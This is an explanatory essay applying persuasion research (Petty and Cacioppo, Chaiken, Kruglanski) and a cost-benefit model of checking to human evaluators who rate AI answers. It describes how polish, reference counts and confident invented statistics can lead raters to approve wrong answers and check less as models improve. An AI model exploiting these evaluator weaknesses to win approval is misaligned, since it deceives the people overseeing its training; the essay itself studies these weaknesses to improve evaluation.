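- **Arguments.** The strong version relied on data, such as a claim that falling test scores had recovered at universities that introduced the exam. The weak version relied more on opinion and anecdote, such as a friend of the author who took such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

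The two versions were the same length and had eight arguments each, so students couldn't judge them by the number of arguments. In a pretest, people found them equally easy to follow. The table shows each group's average attitude to the exam, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Eighteen students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| What students believed | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
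|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, expert report | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Exam next year, high-school report | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, expert report | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Exam in ten years, high-school report | −0.12 | −0.64 |

When the exam could affect them, students who heard strong arguments scored about 1.1 units higher on average than those who heard weak ones, and the source made a difference of only 0.1. When the exam was ten years off, argument strength made a difference of 0.3 and the source made a difference of 0.7. The expert report with weak arguments most closely resembles a fluent answer with a bad argument. Students rejected it when the exam could affect them but viewed it fairly favorably when the exam was ten years off.

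The students with a stake didn't remember any more of the arguments than the others. The number of arguments a student recalled was also almost unrelated to how much she agreed, so her agreement apparently depended on what she thought of the arguments.

Students who heard strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, against 4.9 for those who heard weak ones. The difference between the Princeton label and the high-school label was smaller (6.8 against 5.7). So people judged the author by the arguments, as well as judging the arguments by the author. An evaluator who has just read several cogent answers from an AI system may come to see it as an expert and be less critical of its next answer.

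The evidence is weaker for one half of the result, because the finding that relevance changes the effect of the source only just reached statistical significance. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements featuring either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) pooled the available experiments. When an issue had practical consequences for people, strong arguments persuaded them more and, less consistently, weak ones persuaded them less. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, describes research on whether such a stake makes people think without bias as having "somewhat unstable results". It suggests that a stake has this effect mainly on people who know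 little about the topic beforehand.

Like the students whose exam was ten years away, paid evaluators nearly always lack a personal stake, because the medical or legal answer is for somebody else. But the researchers told the students that they were rating recordings for broadcast quality and did not ask them to judge the arguments, whereas evaluators are asked to do so. The lower half of the table should therefore not be taken as a forecast of what evaluators do.

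### Distraction and the ability to think

Making an exam relevant changes how much students want to think. In an experiment published in 1976, Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock used distraction to change how well students could think. The students listened to a message in favour of raising tuition fees while they watched a screen and noted where an X appeared. The Xs came at one of four rates, from never to every few seconds. Some students heard arguments that were easy to rebut, and others heard ones that were hard to rebut.

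Distraction made the students agree more with the weak message and less with the strong one. It seems to have interfered with the thoughts they would otherwise have had. Distracted students who heard the weak message had fewer objections to it, and those who heard the strong one had fewer thoughts in its favour. If distraction had simply made people more gullible, it would have increased agreement with both messages.

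An evaluator who is keeping a long list of instructions in mind or watching a countdown has less attention left for the answer. On this account, she would rate bad answers more generously and good ones more harshly. Her employer would do better to shorten the instructions or remove the countdown than to raise her pay, which wouldn't restore the lost attention. Still, distraction interferes more easily with a message that students hear once, at the speaker's pace, than with a text that an evaluator can reread.

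### Need for cognition and a disputed replication

Cacioppo and Petty (1982), in *The need for cognition*, used four studies to develop and test a questionnaire that measures how much people enjoy thinking. An employer might hire high scorers as evaluators instead of finding ways to motivate others. However, people with higher general intelligence also scored higher, so those who enjoy thinking may also be better at it, and the questionnaire is not a pure measure of motivation.

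In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris used the questionnaire together with strong and weak arguments, again for a comprehensive exam. Macmillan's textbook page *Need for Cognition* reports that students high in need for cognition favoured the exam more after strong arguments than after weak ones, while students low in need for cognition were less sensitive to the difference. Textbooks have presented this as a standard finding for decades.

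Many Labs 3, a large project in which a number of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, later failed to reproduce the 1983 result. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, gives the figures for the 2,365 people who took part in a laboratory. They found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, and argument strength accounted for about 3% of the variation in their judgements. But the gap wasn't reliably larger for people high in need for cognition, and that larger gap was the main finding of the 1983 experiment.

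Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the project's methods could have hidden the effect. Their theory does imply that some methods will hide it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, people who score low in need for cognition can match the thinking of high scorers when a situation strongly calls for effort. An experiment that makes everyone think hard, or gives nobody much to think about, will therefore show little difference between the two groups. However, this kind of reply is risky because a defender can always find some difference between an original study and its replication.

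In 2017, Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu tested the reply by running a revised procedure alongside the Many Labs 3 procedure. Only the revised procedure produced the original pattern. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Many Labs 3, praised this as a model of scientific criticism in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) and repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people.

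They found the effect again with the revised procedure, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and his co-authors had estimated. They put it at *f*² = 0.025 (plausible range 0.006 to 0.056), and an effect of that size accounts for at most 2.5% of the variation in attitudes. They couldn't confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one used in Many Labs 3, because a difference as large as the one they observed would arise by chance about 13% of the time. They still recommended the revised procedure, with large samples, for future research.

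The effect is therefore probably real and small. A study would need roughly 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025, and about 1,300 if the true figure is at the bottom of the range. Few psychologists in the 1980s used samples near that size. The result suggests that an employer who chose evaluators by this questionnaire would get people only slightly more sensitive to weak arguments. The procedure may matter, as Luttrell and his co-authors claimed, but nine sites were too few to show it.

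Much of the theory is unaffected by the dispute, because need for cognition is only one of several influences on motivation, and the experiments on relevance and distraction changed people's circumstances instead of comparing people who already differed. But those experiments are from the same period and used samples of similar size, so their effect sizes are best treated as approximate.

### Four evaluators and one faulty program

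Suppose four evaluators judge the tidy grading program that turns 62.5 into 62 when it should round halves up. The outcomes below are likely under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, but no experiment has produced them.

Ruth writes Python for a living, has half an hour and takes pride in catching mistakes, so she has the motivation and the ability to follow the central route. She reads the line that rounds the marks and asks herself what `round` does with a half. She either remembers the answer or tests it, then rejects the program.

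Tom has the same skills and the same half hour, but it is the end of his shift and he earns the same whatever he does. He sees clean code with sensible comments and approves it, though he could easily have found the fault. If his supervisor mentions that a school is about to use the program on real pupils, he may open the code again and find the fault in two minutes. Petty and Cacioppo allow for a person taking the central route once he has a reason to.

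Nadia is as conscientious as Ruth, but she can't read Python. According to the elaboration likelihood model, she will process what she can and may have to rely on cues for the rest. She compares the comments with the question line by line and confirms that every grade appears somewhere in the code. After twenty-five minutes, she approves the program in good faith. A bonus might motivate her to reread the comments, but it wouldn't enable her to read the code.

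Phil can't read Python either and doesn't much care. He approves the program in thirty seconds because it looks professional.

The employer receives three approvals and one rejection. The employer can't tell Tom, Nadia and Phil apart from the form, and under a majority vote, Ruth's rejection has no effect. Tom needs a reason to check the code, and Nadia needs a tool or some training. Phil needs both, so an employer who tries only a bonus may conclude that bonuses don't work. If the code had been correct but untidy, the cues might have led all three to reject it.

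### "People verify only when both are high"

Petty and Cacioppo hold that the central route requires both motivation and ability, so more of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. It is therefore partly right to say that people verify an answer only when both are high. Krosnick's formula for satisficing similarly multiplies ability by motivation, though Petty and Cacioppo offer no formula.

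But motivation and ability vary by degree, and so does the amount of thinking they produce. Tom on an average afternoon might read half the code and try a single mark. If he happens to try 63.5, which the program rounds correctly, this partial check leaves him more confident than no check would have. The theory describes what is likely, so a single exception, such as a well-motivated expert who approves a bad program or a bored evaluator who catches the fault, doesn't refute it.

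The sentence also replaces scrutiny with verification. The citizen in the library shows that Petty and Cacioppo counted outside research as part of the most thorough elaboration, but their experiments measured only what people thought and concluded. The Missouri students sat in cubicles with headphones on and couldn't look anything up, so even the most motivated could only compare the arguments with what they already knew. The results are evidence about when people scrutinise, and applying them to verification requires a further assumption.

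That assumption can fail, because scrutiny and verification need different abilities. If Nadia had a button that runs the program and a box for typing in a mark, she could verify the program without being able to scrutinise it. The question mentions halves, so a careful reader might well try 62.5, and she would then see the wrong result without understanding any of the code. If Ruth had never learned Python's rule for rounding halves, she could scrutinise every line with high motivation and skill, and still approve the program without verifying it.

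An evaluator with low motivation may also verify an answer if doing so takes almost no effort. If the form runs a set of tests automatically and shows the result in red, even Phil will probably take it into account. "Only when both are high" is therefore too strict, because evaluators may verify when either motivation or ability is low.

### Strong arguments don't have to be true

The most serious limit on applying the theory to ratings is how it defines a "strong" argument. For the Missouri experiment, Petty and colleagues first tested a pool of arguments on other people. They called an argument strong if its readers had mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they mostly thought of objections. This measures how convincing an argument is to people who think about it. Nobody checked whether the arguments were true, and the experiment didn't require it.

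Some of the strong arguments in these experiments may not have been true. Petty and Cacioppo say that researchers can pick topics that allow for strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information". This is harmless in an experiment on persuasion, provided that the researchers explain it to the participants afterwards. But an invented statistic in a confident paragraph is also a familiar fault of AI answers, and researchers class this kind of material as strong in these experiments.

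Only two of the eight groups in the experiment ended up clearly more favourable to the exam than students who had heard no recording, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam that could affect them. If the claim about recovering test scores had been false, the students with the best reason to think carefully would have been the most misled. Those who believed that the exam was ten years away and that a high-school class had written the report would have been less misled because they did not think carefully about the arguments.

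The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares two answers. The first, that the exam raises scores, is supported by a figure, a mechanism and an example that fit together. The second, that the evidence is mixed, is correct but badly organised and relies on an anecdote. Thinking harder about the text favours the first answer, since its arguments are better if we accept its facts. To reject it, the evaluator has to check whether the figure exists. Careful thought without that check can increase her preference for the wrong answer, the sort of effect Wen and colleagues looked for in AI-written programs.

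Petty and Cacioppo predict that opinions formed by the central route last longer and withstand counterarguments better than opinions based on cues. They expect this partly because people who know they have thought hard are more confident. If so, an evaluator who has reasoned her way to a wrong verdict will defend it on appeal more stubbornly than one who relied on the answer's tone. A reviewer may then take her confidence and detailed reasons as signs of a good verdict.

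Scrutiny can still be useful. Petty and Cacioppo regard careful thought as one of the best ways to form accurate opinions, but warn that someone who sincerely seeks the truth may not find it. Many weak arguments do offer poor evidence for their conclusions. For example, an anecdote about one successful friend is poor evidence for an exam policy, and data from several universities would be better evidence if they were real. How much scrutiny helps an evaluator depends on how many of the wrong answers she sees are badly argued rather than well argued from a wrong fact.

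### Can any result count against the theory?

Critics in communication research, several of them at Michigan State University, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that the theory is hard to falsify. If an expert source can be a cue, an argument, a prompt to think or a source of bias, an experimenter can explain almost any result by choosing one of these roles. The definition of argument strength adds to the worry, because if strong arguments do no better than weak ones, a defender can say that the participants weren't thinking and cite the same result as evidence.

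In replies published in 1987 and 1993, Petty and colleagues argued that the theory also predicts when a feature will have each effect. When people are unlikely to think, a source should work as a cue. When they are very likely to think, the source should serve as evidence or bias their reading of the arguments. In between, it should mainly affect how much they think. Petty and colleagues also said that the pretested arguments are a tool for detecting thought, and that the theory was never meant to explain why some arguments convince people and others don't.

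The reply works for experiments like the one in Missouri. The researchers chose the arguments with other people's help and set the relevance of the exam before anyone heard the recording. If relevance had narrowed the gap between strong and weak arguments, the result would have counted against the theory. Many Labs 3 also shows that one of the theory's predictions can fail. The reply is less convincing when someone uses the theory to explain results after the fact, especially in the middle of the continuum, where a small change in the assumed level of thinking changes the prediction. Most casual uses of the theory to explain evaluators have this problem. If nobody has measured an evaluator's motivation or ability, saying that she took the peripheral route only redescribes her mistake.

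Other critics doubted the two routes themselves. In the Michigan State dissertation *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff preferred Kahneman's 1973 account of attention as a limited supply that grows somewhat when a task demands more. People can divide this supply, so they could attend to the source and the arguments at once. Doing both is compatible with the model's elaboration continuum, and Petty and colleagues denied they had said that people use only one route at a time.

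Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single route to persuasion, in which cues and arguments are both evidence for a conclusion. They pointed out that in most experiments the cue was a short label and the arguments filled a long message. The apparent difference between two kinds of thinking may therefore be a difference between information that is easy to process and information that is hard to process. This account fits rating work fairly well. A rater can see at a glance how many references an answer has, but may need an hour to check whether they support its claims, and both bear on whether the answer is right.

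For predicting evaluators, how sure they must be before they stop checking matters more than whether there is one route or two, and neither account explains it. Ruth could always run one more test. Petty and Cacioppo explain what makes her likely to start thinking about the program, but they give no rule for when she is sure enough to stop.

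## The heuristic-systematic model: checking stops when confidence is sufficient

Shelly Chaiken, a social psychologist working at about the same time as Petty and Cacioppo, did propose a stopping rule. In her heuristic-systematic model, people think about a message until they are as sure of their judgement as they want to be.

Chaiken distinguishes two ways of reaching sufficient confidence. In heuristic processing, a person applies a simple learned rule to a cue, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long argument is a strong one". In systematic processing, the person tries to understand and weigh all the information they have. Systematic processing is close to scrutiny, but it can include verification. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) gives the example of someone who reads as many press reports as possible before forming a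 view on an economic policy.

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) tested the distinction on 207 students at the University of Massachusetts and kept the data from 183. Each student read an interview in which a university administrator first praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave either two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to trimesters. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one.

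Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they had reason to like the administrator. The other students changed their opinions more when he had been pleasant, and the number of arguments made no difference. When an experimenter phoned the students about ten days later under the pretence of a campus survey, opinion change based on the arguments had lasted better than change based on liking the administrator.

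Chaiken explained the choice between the two strategies as a trade-off between reliability and economy. Simple rules save effort, but people who rely on them too much accept or reject some conclusions they would have judged differently after reading the arguments.

### The gap between actual and desired confidence

Chaiken and her colleagues later restated this trade-off in terms of confidence. In their model, people prefer the easier way of reaching a judgement (the least-effort principle), but do more work if it leaves them less confident than they want to be (the sufficiency principle). The level of confidence they want is called the sufficiency threshold. They first try to reach it with cues, and if cues aren't enough, they process the information systematically until they reach the threshold or lack the time or ability to continue.

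An employer who wants more scrutiny can therefore raise the confidence an evaluator wants or lower the confidence she has. Maheswaran and Chaiken reported evidence for the second method in 1991. People who thought their task was important processed a message thoroughly whatever it contained, while people who thought it unimportant did so only when the message clashed with what they had been led to expect. Similarly, a bored evaluator who notices a clumsy mistake next to a list of respected journals might start reading a summary properly because she is less sure of her judgment, even though she cares no more about the task than before.

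Later versions of the model include another condition, which is that people make the effort only if they expect it to close the gap.

Suppose an evaluator wants to be 80% sure that a medical summary is right before she approves it. A polished summary with references leaves her 75% sure at a glance, and a plain one leaves her 55% sure, so the gaps are 5 and 25 points. She can open a source and compare it with the text, a check that 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass. (These numbers are invented.)

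Chaiken's model has no formula for how confidence grows, but we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should. Passing the check multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 90/10, or 9. The polished answer's odds rise from 3:1 to 27:1, a probability of 96%. The plain answer's odds rise from 11:9 to 11:1, a probability of 92%.

| Confidence she wants | Polished answer (75% at a glance) | Plain answer (55% at a glance) |
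|---|---|---|
| 80% | Recognises a journal's name, reaches 80% and approves without opening anything | Opens a source, reaches 92% and approves |
| 95% | Opens a source, reaches 96% and approves | Opens a source, reaches 92% and needs another check |

The journal's name can be a poor cue and still raise her confidence enough that she doesn't check. If she recognised a name in 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, recognising one would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 4/3, raising her confidence from 75% to 80%. With a threshold of 80%, she would therefore verify the plain answer but not the polished one, even if the polished one is no more likely to be right. In the model, checking depends on how sure she feels, and polish can make her feel surer than she should.

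Polish also helps an answer that fails the check. If the source contradicts the polished answer, the odds shift from 3 to 1 that it is right to 3 to 1 that it is wrong. She is then 75% sure that the answer is wrong. That is below the 80% she needs to stop checking, so she may keep looking and find an excuse for it. If the plain answer failed the same check, she would be 88% sure it was wrong and could reject it at once.

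Now suppose she wants to be 95% sure, but the polished summary describes a trial whose report she can't get. She has no practical way to close the 20-point gap, so under this model she won't try very hard. She may approve the answer at 75%, settle for less confidence than she wanted, or skip the answer if the form allows. Warning her about an audit would raise her threshold further and make her less comfortable, but she still wouldn't have anything to check.

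An evaluator can also be wrong about whether checking will help. Someone who can't read Python may give up on a program that she could have tested by typing in a few marks. Another evaluator may reread a summary three times because she expects this to help, and only become more confident in a wrong dose.

### How a cue can bias careful thought

Heuristic and systematic processing can also happen together. If the cue and the content agree, both can add to a person's confidence, which Chaiken calls additivity. If they disagree, careful reading can reduce or cancel the effect of the cue, which she calls attenuation. For example, an evaluator who finds that a dose contradicts its source may stop caring about the number of references. The cue can also change how a person interprets the content, an effect called bias, as when respectable sources make a vague sentence seem stronger.

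Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran found all three effects in an experiment they reported in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). Participants read a description of the XT-100, a new telephone answering machine. The researchers told some participants that only a few people were taking part, that their opinions would carry a lot of weight and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the others that many people were taking part, that individual opinions were unimportant and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

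The description supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or a promotional pamphlet from Kmart, a discount chain. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. With two levels of importance, two sources and three kinds of description, there were twelve groups. Participants then rated the machine and listed their thoughts about the description.

Participants who thought their opinions were unimportant followed the source, regardless of the quality of the arguments. Those who thought their opinions mattered followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or clearly weak. For them, the source had some additional effect if it pointed the same way as the arguments, but none if it pointed the other way.

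When the description was ambiguous, participants who thought their opinions mattered still considered it carefully, but their thoughts were more favourable if they believed it came from *Consumer Reports*, and these thoughts affected their ratings. The source also affected the ratings directly. So making people care stopped a misleading cue from influencing their ratings when the evidence was clear, but not when it was ambiguous. Motivation alone is therefore unlikely to fix ratings of AI answers, which often mix good points with vague ones.

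The participants may have been reasonable. *Consumer Reports* deserves more trust than an advertisement, and it makes sense to read an unclear sentence from a careful tester charitably. But a person risks counting the source's credibility twice, once when she notices the source and again when it makes the arguments seem stronger.

This would matter to the evaluator who wants to be 95% sure. The references have helped raise her confidence to 75%. Suppose they also make her so lenient that 45% of wrong answers pass her comparison with a source, instead of 10%. A pass should then only double the odds that an answer is right, leaving her 86% sure. If she doesn't realise she has been lenient, she will feel 96% sure and stop checking.

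Verification protects her from this mainly when its result is clear. It is much harder to be charitable to a program that returns 62 when the right result is 63 than to a claim that a forty-page paper only partly supports.

Darke, Chaiken and colleagues found a similar bias in 1998 even when people had no arguments to read. They told students that a poll of either ten or 1,000 fellow students had found 80% supporting, or opposing, a comprehensive exam. Students the exam could affect had thoughts that leaned towards the majority's view, but the larger poll persuaded them more. The other students followed the majority regardless of the poll's size. The first group was right to consider size, because even if students were evenly divided, a poll of ten would find at least eight on one side about 11% of the time. Motivation therefore helped people judge how good the cue was, even though the cue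 biased their thoughts.

### Confident of what?

An evaluator with an accuracy motive wants to be confident that her verdict is right. Chaiken and her colleagues later added two other motives that can drive either heuristic or systematic processing. People with a defence motive want to protect a belief they already hold, and those with an impression motive want to express opinions that others will accept. With any of these motives, a person can stop processing when she is confident enough of reaching her goal, even if that goal isn't accuracy.

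Suppose an evaluator's supervisor reviews her scores and she mainly wants to avoid disputes. If she is 95% sure that he will accept a high score for a fluent answer, she has no reason to continue checking, even if she is only 60% sure that the answer is right. If she doesn't know what he thinks, she may give a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, using another rule that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, that a moderate opinion is least likely to cause disagreement.

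Asking her to write more reasons may not reveal the motive. In an experiment that Chen, Shechter and Chaiken reported in 1996, people expected to discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should announce election results while polls were still open. They first read stories designed to make them think about either finding the truth or getting along with others, and then read a balanced essay on the issue.

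Both groups listed the same number of relevant thoughts, but only the thoughts of the people primed to get along leaned towards the partner's supposed opinion. Two evaluators could likewise write equally detailed explanations even if one is trying to find the better answer and the other is trying to justify the answer her supervisor seems to prefer.

A defence motive can make checking one-sided. Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken reported in 1997 that students with a stake in a campus issue criticised an opinion poll less, and rated it as more reliable, when it supported their interests. When arguments were also available, an unfavourable poll seemed to lower their confidence and make them think more, while a favourable one seemed to give them enough confidence to stop. An evaluator who believes that a treatment works may similarly open the sources of a summary that contradicts her view, but approve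 one that supports it without opening them. She will then miss more errors in the summaries she agrees with, even if every check she makes is competent.

### Evaluators who valued the number of references

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge chatbots' answers. Three evaluators separately assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The study had three rounds, with ten, seven and six questions. In the first two, the evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and relevance. In the third, they reported errors in answers to questions designed to mislead the chatbots, for example by asking about events that never happened. Two analysts judged the answers themselves before reviewing the evaluators' scores and comments.

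The analysts concluded that the evaluators valued dense answers and large numbers of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. In the second round, some answers with outdated or inaccessible sources still received good scores. In the third round, Gemini correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education didn't exist, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field, as if they answered the question. None of the three evaluators reported this.

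These findings fit the heuristic-systematic model. A large number of references may raise an evaluator's confidence enough for her to stop checking. The evaluators also reported an overwhelming mental load, which would have made systematic processing harder. They were academics who knew the purpose of the study, so ignorance of AI's faults doesn't easily explain the failures.

But the study is a weak test of the model. All six people involved, including one who managed the procedure, belonged to the research team and came from a single institution. Oliveira and colleagues didn't give evaluators the same text with different numbers of references, so they couldn't separate the effect of the references from that of length or content. They also didn't measure confidence, and they dropped the assessment of citations from the first round because of a mistake in preparing the materials.

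The pattern wasn't consistent, because evaluators sometimes marked down answers that had credible sources and correct facts. They also confused the qualities they were supposed to judge, such as correctness and depth. A long answer may therefore have scored high because an evaluator judged the wrong quality, rather than because she stopped checking too early. The study is best read as a detailed description of three people's habits, which a larger experiment could test.

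### Where the two theories differ

Chaiken agrees with Petty and Cacioppo that careful thought requires motivation and ability. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, note that both theories also allow people to use cues and think about arguments at the same time. However, cues lose influence as people think more in Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, while cues and careful thought can both have a strong influence in Chaiken's model.

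Suppose a careful evaluator sees two versions of a correct summary, and only one has a long list of respectable references. If she uses the list only as a cue, Petty and Cacioppo would expect it to have little effect on her score. Chaiken would expect her to score the version with the list higher, because the references and the content both favor a high score.

Most early experiments favoured Petty and Cacioppo on this point. Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly acknowledged in 1989 that studies had overwhelmingly found attenuation among people able and willing to read carefully. They blamed the usual design, in which researchers combine good and bad sources with strong and weak arguments, so that the source contradicts the arguments in half the groups. The answering-machine experiment did find additivity, but Petty and Cacioppo could reply that careful readers treated *Consumer Reports* as a relevant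 argument, so this result doesn't clearly decide between the theories.

The theories also differ on what happens when an issue matters more to someone. Petty and Cacioppo expect people to rely less on cues. Chaiken and her colleagues expect more systematic processing too, but argue that importance can also make people more alert to cues. Sorrentino and colleagues reported in 1988 that people who prefer certainty were more influenced by a source's expertise when the issue mattered to them personally. If such a person were evaluating an answer about a drug dose and heard that it would go to a patient, they might look harder for signs that its author is an expert without checking the dose.

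### Cues and arguments as one kind of evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel is a single-route theory in which cues and arguments both work through if-then beliefs. Someone who believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned will conclude that freon should be banned if they hear that it harms the ozone layer. Someone who believes that experts are right will reach the same conclusion by the same kind of reasoning if they hear that an expert wants freon banned. In *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, Kruglanski (2020) puts cues and arguments about whether a product is worth buying into the same if-then form.

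Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to caplets and tablets of the same painkiller, where the dose may matter a great deal but the shape doesn't. They argue that persuasion depends on how relevant the evidence seems to the person, how hard it is to process and when she receives it. Someone with little motivation will use whatever evidence is easy to process, whether it is a cue or an argument. A complicated cue should need as much motivation as a complicated argument. They reported four new studies whose results fitted their theory.

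Chaiken's work shows why the line between cues and arguments is hard to draw. In her 1980 experiment, she treated the number of arguments as part of the content, and only students with a reason to care responded to it. Chaiken and Ledgerwood later listed the number of arguments among the cues that people can use with little effort.

Fifteen commentaries responded to the unimodel, including ones by Petty, Chaiken, Eagly and their colleagues. Defenders of the older theories can fairly object that Petty and Cacioppo already allowed a fact about a source to count as an argument. For example, a source's good looks might be an argument for a beauty product. A good mood is harder for the unimodel to explain. It can make people favour a message more when they are giving it little thought, yet a mood isn't obviously evidence for anything. Under the unimodel, the mood would have to work through a belief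 such as "if I feel good about this, it must be good". Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) replied to the commentaries in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* and, as the title suggests, kept to their view.

The unimodel's emphasis on difficulty is useful for understanding evaluators even if there are two kinds of processing. The number of references and their credibility are both facts about an answer's sources rather than arguments for its claims, but the number is much easier to judge. Calling both of them cues would hide that difference. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators apparently used the number of references and neglected their credibility.

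The unimodel also suggests a way to reduce the bias that Chaiken and Maheswaran found. A source label usually comes before the arguments and may affect how people read them. An employer could hide the references until the evaluator has read the text and recorded a first judgement, then reveal the references for checking the claims. An experiment would need to test whether this works, and some evaluators might just defend their first judgement.

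Two evaluators with the same tools and the same answer may still stop checking at different points, so difficulty isn't the only factor. Chaiken's model attributes the difference to their confidence thresholds. It explains what an evaluator does when she wants to be 80% or 95% sure, but not how much she values an extra point of confidence.

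## Checking as a choice between cost and benefit

An economist would start by comparing how much a correct verdict is worth to the evaluator with how much effort she needs to reach one. Psychologists who study mental effort now reason similarly, and some researchers have tested the idea on people working with an AI. Because the comparison includes the evaluator's motivation, ability and doubt, we can use it to work out when checking stops being worth the effort.

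### When a check pays

Take an evaluator who will approve an answer unless she finds something wrong with it. If the answer is right, she reaches the correct verdict without checking. If it is wrong, a check helps her only if it turns up the error. Four quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance, as she sees it, that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the chance that her check finds an error if there is one
- *B*, how much better off she is with a right verdict than with a wrong one
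- *c*, what the check costs her in time and effort

The check turns a wrong verdict into a right one with probability *p* × *d*, and each time this happens she gains *B*. On average, then, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *B* > *c*

Suppose she thinks that one answer in five is wrong (*p* = 0.2), her check would find 80% of errors (*d* = 0.8), and a right verdict is worth 50 cents to her. The check is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $0.50 = $0.08. If she values her time at $15 an hour, 8 cents pays for about 19 seconds. If she thinks that only one answer in fifty is wrong, the check is worth 0.8 cents, or about 2 seconds. (All these numbers are invented.)

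Nineteen seconds is enough to check a simple factual claim, which practised people can label in about ten, but not the kind of sentence that Google DeepMind's participants researched, which took them about 143 seconds each. That much time costs 60 cents, so a correct verdict would have to be worth $3.72 to her at *p* = 0.2, and $37 at *p* = 0.02.

The rule can also be used to calculate the confidence threshold in Chaiken's model. When it is rearranged, the evaluator should check while *p* is above *c* / (*d* × *B*). For a check that costs 4 cents, this is 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%, so she can stop once she is 90% sure that the answer is right. If a right verdict were worth $1 to her, she would want to be 95% sure before stopping.

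Motivation mostly affects *B*, and ability mostly affects *d* and *c*. Tom, at the end of his shift, has a *B* close to zero. Nadia can't read Python, so her *d* is close to zero. Motivation can also affect *c*, since someone who dislikes mental effort has a higher *c* for the same check, and we would normally call that a lack of motivation.

The wording of an answer can change *p* or *c*. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for a deadline without showing the notice. The phrase may lower a reader's *p* but doesn't change *c*. A link to the notice would lower *c*.

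The rule makes the simplifying assumption that checking never leads the evaluator to reject a correct answer. If her check wrongly flags 3% of correct answers and she rejects them, checking still makes her more accurate at *p* = 0.2. But it makes her less accurate at *p* = 0.02, because out of every thousand answers she rejects about 29 correct ones and catches only 16 wrong ones. In that case she would do better not to check, even if checking took no effort.

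### Better answers, less checking

As errors get rarer, the evaluator has less reason to look for them. If she judges 1,000 answers, estimates the error rate accurately, and spends ten seconds on each check, then with *d* and *B* as before, checking is worth the time only when more than about 10% of answers are wrong.

When 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the evaluator checks all 1,000, catches 160 of the wrong ones and approves the other 40. If a better model gets only 90 wrong, she stops checking and approves all 90. She now approves more than twice as many wrong answers, even though the model's error rate has fallen by more than half. If only 20 are wrong, she approves fewer wrong answers than at the start, but her false positive rate is 100% because she approves all 20. Real people wouldn't stop checking so abruptly, and an evaluator who does isn't being careless by her own standards,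 since she values the time she saves more than avoiding the mistakes.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which a better AI gives people less incentive to make an effort, so a person and a better AI together may do worse than a person and a weaker one. He tested it on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. According to a description quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and did worse than those with the weaker one.

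*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), summarising what seems to be the same experiment, reports that with the better AI the more experienced recruiters did worse than the inexperienced ones. This fits poorly with the simple rule, under which skill lowers *c* and raises *d* and so should encourage checking. Perhaps experienced people noticed sooner that the AI was good, or valued their time more. It was also an advice study, so it applies only partly to evaluators.

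### Who loses when a verdict is wrong

The 50 cents could come from an audit. If a supervisor rechecks one verdict in twenty, and a mistake costs the evaluator $10 in lost work, a right verdict is worth 0.05 × $10 to her, plus whatever she gains in pride. The developer's loss is of another kind, because a wrong answer that she approves may end up training a model that other people rely on. If the developer puts that loss at $20, the two of them should want very different amounts of checking:

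| Chance of error | Time worth spending, for the evaluator (*B* = $0.50) | Time worth spending, for the developer (*B* = $20) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 2% | 2 seconds | 77 seconds |

Twenty dollars may be far too much for one verdict, since a single mistake among hundreds of thousands of verdicts hardly changes a reward model. The gap becomes serious when many evaluators skip the same check, because each saves a minute while the developer receives the same mistake repeatedly.

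How a company pays evaluators also affects *c*. An evaluator on a fixed fee per task gives up her own time when she checks. If she earns an hourly wage, the company pays for that time, and she bears only the effort and the risk of missing a target. Hourly pay therefore removes part of the conflict between her interests and the company's, unless the company restores it by setting a quota.

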